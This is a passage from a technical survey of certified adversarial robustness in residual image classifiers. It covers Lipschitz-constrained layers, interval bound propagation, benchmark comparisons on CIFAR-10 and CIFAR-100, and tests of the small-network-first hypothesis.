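The absolute values can also make T larger than necessary. Suppose three neurons have weight vectors of length 1 whose pairwise products are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The largest eigenvalue of WWᵀ is 1.5, so entries of 1.5 in T would be enough, but the absolute values in each row sum to 2. The branch then has three quarters of the strength the proof allows. IBP loses precision in the same way. Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that the row-sum rule may be too conservative, but finding the best T would require solving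 an optimisation problem for every layer.

### The price of a full skip path

A full identity on the skip path leaves the branch very little freedom. Suppose all the ReLUs are off, so the layer passes its input on unchanged. If one neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weights g then switches on, the layer multiplies changes in its input by I + gwᵀ. This matrix lengthens some vector unless g points in exactly the opposite direction to w. For example, a neuron that adds a tenth of x₁ to x₂ makes the layer stretch one direction by about 5%.

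The outgoing weights are therefore a negative, scaled copy of the incoming ones. Araujo and colleagues' general inequality for Hx + Gφ(Wx) gives the same result, because setting H = I forces G to equal −Wᵀ times a non-negative diagonal matrix. A convex potential layer applies two convolutions but has the trainable weights of only one.

A weaker skip path would let the branch reinforce the input as well as oppose it. With a single input, the branch's slope must lie between −2 and 0 when H = 1, but between −1.5 and 0.5 when H = 0.5.

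Stacking layers removes some of these limits. A single convex potential layer can't rotate its input, because its Jacobian is always symmetric, but two layers can, since two reflections make a rotation.

Meunier and colleagues state in an appendix that no stack of layers, however deep, can produce certain linear maps with Lipschitz constant 1 or less, even when each layer may be any linear gradient step that the proof permits. This appears to be a mistake. Any square matrix that never lengthens a vector is the product of an orthogonal matrix and a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, and the orthogonal matrix is itself a product of reflections. Each of these factors is a permitted step, so a finite stack can produce the map.

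A later result also suggests that the restriction matters less in deep networks. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that residual networks built from such gradient steps can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired, given enough width and depth. With suitable linear maps between the blocks, a fixed width is enough. The paper also states an extension to functions with several outputs, the case that matters for classifiers, although Brau and colleagues describe that case as unknown. The theorem doesn't establish how many layers a given function needs or whether training would find the right weights.

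### The absolute value with and without a skip path

The absolute value shows what the skip path adds to a ReLU network. A plain network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the two weight matrices each have norm √2. Scaling both to norm 1 keeps the Lipschitz bound at 1 but changes the output to |x|/2, which halves every gradient. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that no plain ReLU network with such norm limits can represent the absolute value while preserving the gradient. A convex potential layer, which has a skip path, can compute −|x| with one neuron and without this halving.

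However, this advantage depends on bounding each plain layer separately. Sandwich, a layer without a skip path, comes from the same family of matrix inequalities and bounds two weight matrices and the ReLU between them together. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) gives its form as

√2·AᵀΨ ReLU(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I,

where Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix. With one input and two neurons, setting A = (1, 1)/√2, B = (1, −1)/√2, Ψ = I and b = 0 satisfies the condition, and the layer outputs exactly |x|. The product of its weight norms is 2, but its proven constant is 1. So bounding the nonlinear layer as a whole is what matters in this example, and a skip path is only one way to do so.

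### Training up to 1,000 layers

Meunier and colleagues trained convex potential networks with 100, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000 convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, without batch normalisation, dropout or gradient clipping. All the networks trained, though the deepest needed a few epochs before their accuracy began to rise.

The skip path helps here because it preserves signals in directions that the weights would otherwise shrink. Suppose a weight matrix scales one direction by 1 and another by 0.1. A plain layer with spectral normalisation shrinks signals in the second direction to a tenth of their size, so almost nothing is left after ten such layers. A convex potential layer with the same weights multiplies those signals by at least 0.98.

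But depth brought no gain in accuracy. Meunier and colleagues report only standard accuracy for these runs, and every network had just 30 channels, so the experiment shows that the layers are stable but not that a deep certified network is useful. Networks this deep can also be trained without skip connections. Meunier and colleagues cite a 2018 paper that did so with a 10,000-layer convolutional network by choosing starting weights that preserve the size of the signal.

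Fazlyab and colleagues also warn that if the true constant of each layer is below 1, a deep stack can shrink differences between inputs too much, and the certificate does not reflect the extra robustness. They therefore scale each layer so that its guaranteed constant is slightly above 1, then use their sharper bound for the whole network.

### Comparisons with orthogonal layers

Meunier and colleagues compared convex potential networks of four sizes with plain networks built from Cayley and SOC layers, which they retrained. The certified accuracies below are for a radius of 36/255, and the training times are for CIFAR-10.

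| Network | Skip path | Seconds per epoch | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 certified | CIFAR-100 certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL-S, 27 layers | yes | 22 | 75.6% | 62.3% | 29.9% |
| Cayley | no | 31 | 74.6% | 61.4% | 29.2% |
| SOC-10 | no | 33 | 77.6% | 62.0% | 34.3% |
| CPL-M, 40 layers | yes | 40 | 76.8% | 63.3% | 31.1% |
| SOC-20 | no | 52 | 78.0% | 62.7% | 34.4% |
| CPL-L, 105 layers | yes | 93 | 77.7% | 63.9% | 31.8% |
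| CPL-XL, 135 layers | yes | 163 | 78.5% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

At similar training times, the ranking depends on the dataset. CPL-M leads SOC-20 by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 but trails it by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100. Even CPL-XL, which takes about three times as long per epoch, stays below SOC-20 on CIFAR-100. Increasing the depth from 27 to 135 layers and widening the layers gained only 2.1 points on CIFAR-10.

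Under a ten-step attack, by contrast, the residual networks did much better. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.8, CPL-S was more than ten points ahead of SOC-10. Meunier and colleagues suggest that their networks' true constant is well below 1, whereas orthogonal layers preserve distances exactly. If so, convex potential networks are much more robust than their certificates show. A ten-step attack is fairly weak, though, and may overstate the difference.

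Replacing the scaled step 2/‖W‖² with a fixed step of 1 raised standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 85.1%, but the network no longer had a known Lipschitz constant and therefore had no certificate.

AOL and SLL offer the closest comparison between a plain layer and its residual counterpart, since both choose T from row sums. The comparison needs corrected SLL figures because the first SLL code did not guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1. The code added 10⁻⁶ to qᵢ in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In a layer with one neuron and q = 10⁻⁶, this halves T, so the layer computes x − 4ReLU(x), which triples the size of positive inputs. Kai Hu, the first author of the LiResNet paper, reported the problem, and Araujo and colleagues published new results. At a radius of 1, the certified accuracy of the largest SLL network on CIFAR-10 fell from 27.3% to between 20.6% and 21.5%, depending on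 the fix. At a radius of 36/255, it fell from 65.8%, the figure in the earlier comparison with LiResNet, to less than 65%.

The table uses the corrected figures for SLL with one of the two fixes, in which the code takes the exponential of each q.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL Large (plain) | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% | 23.7% |
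| CIFAR-10 | SLL Large (residual) | 72.6% | 64.2% | 55.1% | 46.6% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | AOL Large (plain) | 43.7% | 33.7% | 26.3% | 20.7% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL Large (residual) | 47.2% | 36.2% | 27.8% | 21.5% | 7.9% |

The two networks are similar in size. On CIFAR-10, the plain network (AOL) has 136 million parameters and the residual network (SLL) has 118 million. They tie in certified accuracy at the smallest radius, and AOL does better at the others. On CIFAR-100, SLL does clearly better at small radii but only barely better at a radius of 1.

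Several other differences could explain these gaps. The architectures differ, and AOL has no equivalent of SLL's trainable q values. On CIFAR-100, SLL also used last-layer normalisation, which Meunier and colleagues found to improve every method they tried on that dataset. The training loss includes an offset that sets the target margin, and Araujo and colleagues found that a larger offset lowers standard accuracy and raises certified accuracy at large radii. A larger effective offset could therefore explain AOL's lower standard accuracy and its lead at large radii on CIFAR-10.

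Learning rates also make fair comparisons difficult. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) used a rate of about 0.4 for convex potential layers, 0.1 for SOC and 0.025 for AOL. Using the same rate for every layer could therefore strongly favour one of them. The same paper observes that 1-Lipschitz networks generally seem to have more trouble fitting the training data than generalising from it, so restricting what each layer can express is likely to matter.

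Brau and colleagues cite a systematic comparison from 2024, *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, as evidence that the residual term in convex potential layers and SLL improves performance. Fabio Brau co-wrote both papers. In the newer one, he and his colleagues give no figures for the effect and do not rank the layers, on the grounds that the best choice depends on memory, computing budget, architecture and radius.

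Newer networks without skip paths have reached considerably higher certified accuracy. The largest corrected SLL network, with 236 million parameters, reached 64.8% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, which is 6.4 points below the 64-million-parameter LipNeXt. The two networks also differ in their loss and optimiser, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of the skip path.

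## Learning a smaller provable network first

Mirman and colleagues proposed the small-network-first hypothesis to explain how ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 could train on interval bounds. It describes an order of events, which measurements during training could confirm or refute. If it is right, a residual network under certified training should behave as follows:

- Early in training, the branches add little to the interval width.
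- Deleting a branch at that stage costs little certified accuracy.
- The branches' share of the width grows later.
- A network forced to start small does at least as well as one trained whole.

In a stack of L blocks where each branch contributes a, only one path skips every branch, so the other paths supply 1 − 1/(1 + a)ᴸ of the width. With ten blocks, this share rises from 18% at a = 0.02 to 84% at a = 0.2, and the hypothesis implies a rise of roughly this kind.

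Deleting a branch can help as well as hurt under interval bounds, because it divides the interval width by 1 + a. If a branch adds more to the width than to the margin between classes, it lowers the certified margin, and deleting it could raise certified accuracy.

Two papers from 2016 studied deletion, path length and effective depth in ordinary training, where no bound enters the loss.

### Deleting blocks from a trained network

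Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a 110-layer network with 54 residual blocks on CIFAR-10. They deleted one branch at a time, leaving its skip path in place. Deleting a branch made a noticeable difference only in the blocks that reduce resolution. By contrast, deleting any layer from a 15-layer plain network reduced its accuracy to chance.

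Deleting more branches raised the error gradually, to about 20% after ten deletions. That is about three times the 6.10% error that Veit and colleagues report for a complete network, though they call the increase slight. Swapping blocks also raised the error gradually, even though it created paths that had never existed during training.

They attribute this resilience to the number of paths that remain. A path remains only if it crosses none of the deleted branches. Removing ten of the 54 branches leaves 34% of the paths that cross five branches but only 0.04% of those that cross 27, so deletion mainly removes long paths.

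These experiments deleted branches after training had finished. Under the hypothesis, deletion should do little harm near the start of training but more by the end, when the branches should have become useful. The small effect of deleting branches from a finished network therefore doesn't support the proposed order. The experiments also measured ordinary accuracy, and a deletion that leaves the predicted class unchanged may still reduce the margin required for a proof.

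### Which paths carry the gradient

Veit and colleagues also measured how much gradient reaches the input through paths of different lengths. They passed a batch of images forward through the whole trained network, then sent the gradient back along a single path. For a path of length k, they chose k blocks at random and sent the gradient through the residual branch in those blocks and the skip path in the rest. They took 1,000 measurements for each length.

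The gradient along a path shrank roughly exponentially with the number of branches the path crossed. Multiplying the average gradient size at each path length by the number of paths of that length showed that almost all the gradient came from paths crossing 5 to 17 branches. These are only 0.45% of all paths, since most cross about half of the 54 branches.

One experiment tested whether training needs the longer paths by retraining the network from scratch with a random 23 of its 54 branches active in each batch. The average path then crossed 11.5 branches. The error was 5.96%, which was not statistically significantly different from the 6.10% for ordinary training.

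Short paths were enough for training, but the network didn't grow, because each batch used 23 branches throughout training. Over many batches, every branch was trained. The gradients were measured in an already trained network, so they can't show whether the effective paths were shorter early in training.

If a residual network relies mostly on its short paths, a designer could build a shorter network directly. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) describes a network whose blocks each add several branches in parallel. A 14-layer version with ten branches per block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10. Two 110-layer residual networks with the same number of parameters (1.7 million) had errors of 6.61% and 6.37%.

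This arrangement could matter more for interval bounds than for ordinary accuracy. If 60 branches each contribute a = 0.2, placing them one per block multiplies the interval width by 1.2⁶⁰, or about 56,000. Arranging them as six blocks of ten parallel branches multiplies it by (1 + 10 × 0.2)⁶ = 729. This assumes that each branch contributes the same amount in both arrangements, which might not hold after training.

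### Effective depth during ordinary training

Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, argue that a residual network starts as a mixture of mostly shallow networks and that the mixture becomes deeper during training.

Their analysis splits the loss of a simplified network by path length. With p layers, paths of length r receive a weight proportional to

C(p − 1, r − 1)·βʳ,

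where β increases with the scale of the network's weights. This has the same binomial form as the earlier formula for interval width, with β in place of a. In a very deep network, almost all the weight falls on paths whose length is close to β/(1 + β) times the full depth. That fraction is 9% for β = 0.1, 33% for β = 0.5 and 67% for β = 2. With common starting weights, β is below 1, so paths shorter than half the depth dominate.

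Batch normalisation can make the initial network effectively even shallower, because later branches start with little influence. In one calculation, each normalised branch adds 1 to the mean square of the signal, so after 25 layers the signal has a typical size of about 5, while the next branch adds a term of typical size 1.

The normalisation scales then control how the mixture changes. Littwin and Wolf show, for a network with one skip connection, that the scales of the skipped layers increase when the gradient through the long path exceeds the gradient through the short one. This can happen when the short path approaches a local minimum. The long path then gains influence, and the network can use more of its depth. This resembles the mechanism in the small-network-first hypothesis, except that the loss does not require the short network to be provable.

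The experimental evidence is limited. In a ten-layer residual network trained to separate 50 artificial classes, the normalisation scales rose steadily during training, and in a network without normalisation, the size of the weights rose instead. The theory also depends on assumptions that Littwin and Wolf say do not hold, such as that copies of the same input value on different paths are independent.

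Even if their account is right for ordinary training, a network that starts out behaving like a shallow one may still have the interval bound of a deep one, because a branch that adds little to the signal can add a lot to the interval width. In a branch with two 3×3 convolutions over 64 channels, each convolution multiplies the ratio of interval width to signal by 13.5, by the calculation in the section on initialisation, so the two together multiply it by about 182. If normalisation makes the branch's signal a fifth as large as the skip path's, the branch's interval is still about 36 times as wide as the skip path's.

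Certified training, unlike ordinary training, also penalises a larger branch for widening the interval. In a certified network with ten blocks, the interval widens by a factor of 6.2 when *a* is 0.2 and by a factor of 57.7 when *a* is 0.5.

### The order that a growing radius creates

Certified training commonly increases the perturbation radius gradually, which may work against the order in the hypothesis. Warm-up usually begins with ordinary training, when a branch can help classification and the loss does not penalize its interval width.

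The recipe that Mirman and colleagues used for ResNet-34 begins with a long phase in which the bound has no weight in the loss. This phase lasts 200 epochs as the paper defines the schedule, or 40 if the schedule's two durations follow the order in ETH SRI's code guide. Either way, the whole network trains on unperturbed images before the bound affects any of its parameters. If Littwin and Wolf are right, the network's effective depth may already have increased by then.

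A small provable network could still emerge, but training with the bound would first have to shrink the branches that ordinary training had enlarged, and those branches would then have to grow again. Measurements to test the hypothesis should therefore start when the bound is added to the loss, as well as at the first epoch.

Increasing the radius ε doesn't by itself favour short paths. With fixed weights and no ReLUs, the half-width after L blocks is (1 + a)ᴸ·ε, so doubling ε doubles every path's contribution and leaves its share of the total unchanged. Increasing ε does change how much a branch widens the bounds relative to its benefit.

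Suppose that raising a by 1 in a single block adds 0.02 to the margin between two classes. The same change adds ε to the half-width of that margin. The certified margin therefore rises by 0.01 at a radius of ε = 0.01, but falls by about 0.011 at ε = 8/255 (about 0.031). Training would enlarge this branch early in warm-up and shrink it later, which is the opposite of the hypothesis.

ResNet-34's recipe phases in provable training even more gradually. It enlarges both the sampling region and the box's share of that region, so halfway through the increase, the box's half-width is only a quarter of its final value. At that point, the bound's weight in the loss is half its final value.

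A branch may become more useful as later layers learn to use its features, so the reverse order isn't inevitable. If its benefit grows faster than the radius, the branch could grow throughout warm-up. It could also grow after the radius stops increasing. Only measurements of the branches during training would show when they grow.

Shi and colleagues suggest that a long warm-up can be seen as a search for better starting weights for training at the full radius. This would explain why warm-up helps even when no smaller network is trained first. Their plain CNN-7 also trains with warm-up, although it has no short paths.

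The zeroed filters in Wong and colleagues' networks and the dead ReLUs in CNN-7 suggest that certified training may start with a large network and end up using only part of it. But both findings come from finished networks, so they don't show how residual branches changed during training. Some branches could have grown while other parts of the network went unused.

### Training one layer after another

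*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) introduced convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT), which uses a more deliberate curriculum. It combines an attack with a convex relaxation and freezes the layers in order, starting at the input.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, describe the training objective at each stage. The procedure works as follows:

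1. Train all the layers, moving gradually from the ordinary loss to a loss on attacked images.
2. Freeze the first layer and compute a zonotope that contains every output it can produce within the allowed radius.
3. Search that zonotope for the point that gives the highest loss, and train the remaining layers on it.
4. Freeze the next layer, extend the zonotope through it and repeat.

Each stage begins with the loss from the previous one and moves linearly to the new loss. This avoids a sudden change in the loss when another layer freezes.

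The attack can reach points that no real input produces. In the worked example, the residual block's true output lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but the zonotope extends from −0.75 to 0.75, so an attack on the later layers could use 0.6. If those layers classify the whole zonotope correctly, the loose bound no longer prevents a proof. But the attack may miss the worst point in the zonotope, so a network that classifies the attacked points correctly during training is not yet certified.

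COLT also penalises loose bounds in the next layer before freezing it. For an unstable ReLU with input interval [l, u], the penalty is proportional to −l·u, which is 1 for [−1, 1] but only 0.19 for [−0.1, 1.9], an interval of the same width. The penalty is zero once the ReLU is stable.

On CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 2/255, Balunovic and Vechev report 78.4% accuracy and 60.5% certified accuracy for COLT, compared with 71.5% and 54.0% for the best concurrent method. At 8/255, COLT had lower certified accuracy than ordinary IBP training in Mao and colleagues' comparison.

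COLT starts with every layer present and trains fewer of them at each stage, fixing those nearest the input first. It therefore does not test the small-network-first hypothesis, which concerns short paths that run all the way from input to output.

If COLT were applied to a residual network and a stage ended inside a block, the region would have to include the value on the skip path as well as the hidden values in the branch. Ending each stage after a complete block would avoid this, but the branches would still be active from the start.

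### Stages compared with a growing radius

De Palma and colleagues developed IBP-R as a simpler alternative to COLT. It trains all the layers together while the radius grows, which makes it useful for comparing the two curricula.

IBP-R attacks images within a radius at least 1.6 times the one it aims to certify. It also uses interval bounds to penalise unstable ReLUs in every layer. If the attack finds an adversarial example for an image, IBP-R drops the penalty for that image, because tighter bounds can't prove robustness where an adversarial example exists.

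At 2/255, IBP-R reached 78.19% standard accuracy and 61.97% certified accuracy on average, in less than a third of COLT's training time. Its certified accuracy is about 1.5 points higher than Balunovic and Vechev report for COLT, and its standard accuracy is almost the same. At 8/255, De Palma and colleagues describe the two methods as competitive, and IBP-R takes little more than half as long to train.

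Differences between the verifiers may explain some of the gap at 2/255. De Palma and colleagues used a branch-and-bound verifier, which splits unstable ReLUs into separate cases, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per image. COLT's certification code depends on the exact solver Gurobi, and certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days, according to the code guide (*COLT*, Balunovic and Vechev, 2020).

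The comparison still shows that this level of certified accuracy doesn't require training one layer after another. A gradual start may be necessary, though, since IBP-R also moves from an ordinary loss to a harder one and increases the radius from zero. COLT is harder to tune, since Balunovic and Vechev used a different radius and penalty strength at each stage.

### Small networks found after training

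Pruning is another way to look for the small network in the hypothesis. One removes weights, channels or whole branches from a trained network and checks whether the remaining sub-network still performs well. If that sub-network can be certified, the large network contains a smaller provable one.

The existence of such a sub-network would not show that training learned it first. All the branches could have developed together, with some becoming unnecessary by the end. Pruning can also create a provable sub-network that did not exist before, because setting weights to zero removes their contributions to the interval width. If pruning includes further training, the sub-network's final performance is even weaker evidence of the original order of learning.

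A better test would use copies of the network saved during training. After choosing a sub-network from the final network, a researcher could extract the same connections from each saved copy and certify the resulting sub-networks without retraining. The hypothesis would gain support if the short-path sub-network became provable well before the full network, and if adding the branches later improved classification without losing most of the proofs.

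ResNet-18's shortest path uses only about 12% of the image's pixels, so its failure early in training would not rule out a slightly larger provable sub-network. Testing several sizes would avoid this problem, but the researcher should choose them in advance, because in a search over enough sub-networks, one might appear to have been learned first by chance.

### Making the network start small

A direct experiment would compare networks whose residual branches start at zero with networks that use ordinary starting weights. If the last weight layer in each branch is zero and has no bias, the branch outputs zero and adds no interval width. An identity skip path then carries the signal unchanged, and the branch can add width only after training changes those weights.

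Interval bounds would discourage that growth, just as they pushed the branch weight c towards zero in the worked example. Initialising branches at zero could therefore enforce the order in the hypothesis, but it could also leave useful branches unused. The comparison would need the same architecture, training time and verifier, since a difference in any of these could hide the effect of the starting weights.

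Stochastic depth trains a random subset of the residual blocks on each batch, as in the experiment with 23 active branches. A network that Veit and colleagues trained this way was only slightly more resilient to the deletion of blocks than an ordinary residual network.

Using stochastic depth with interval bounds creates a mismatch between training and testing. With a = 0.2, 23 active blocks multiply the interval width by about 66, while all 54 multiply it by about 19,000. A low certified loss on the smaller networks would therefore be weak evidence about the full network's bound. Either training would have to include all the blocks before it ends, or the certificate would have to be for a fixed smaller network. Selecting blocks at random throughout training also wouldn't test whether one small network is learned first.

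Adding blocks during training would match the hypothesis more closely. One could train a small network to a useful certified accuracy, then insert residual blocks whose branches initially output zero. The new blocks would at first leave the predictions and interval bounds unchanged, so every existing certificate would remain valid. Further training could show whether the extra depth improves accuracy while preserving those certificates.

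But a plain network can grow in the same way. After a ReLU, all values are zero or positive, so a new layer with identity weights and another ReLU passes them on unchanged. IBP is exact for that layer and doesn't widen the bounds. An experiment that grew only a residual network could show that starting small helps, but not that skip connections were responsible for the improvement. Growing a plain network alongside it, with the same added layers and training schedule, would separate the two effects.
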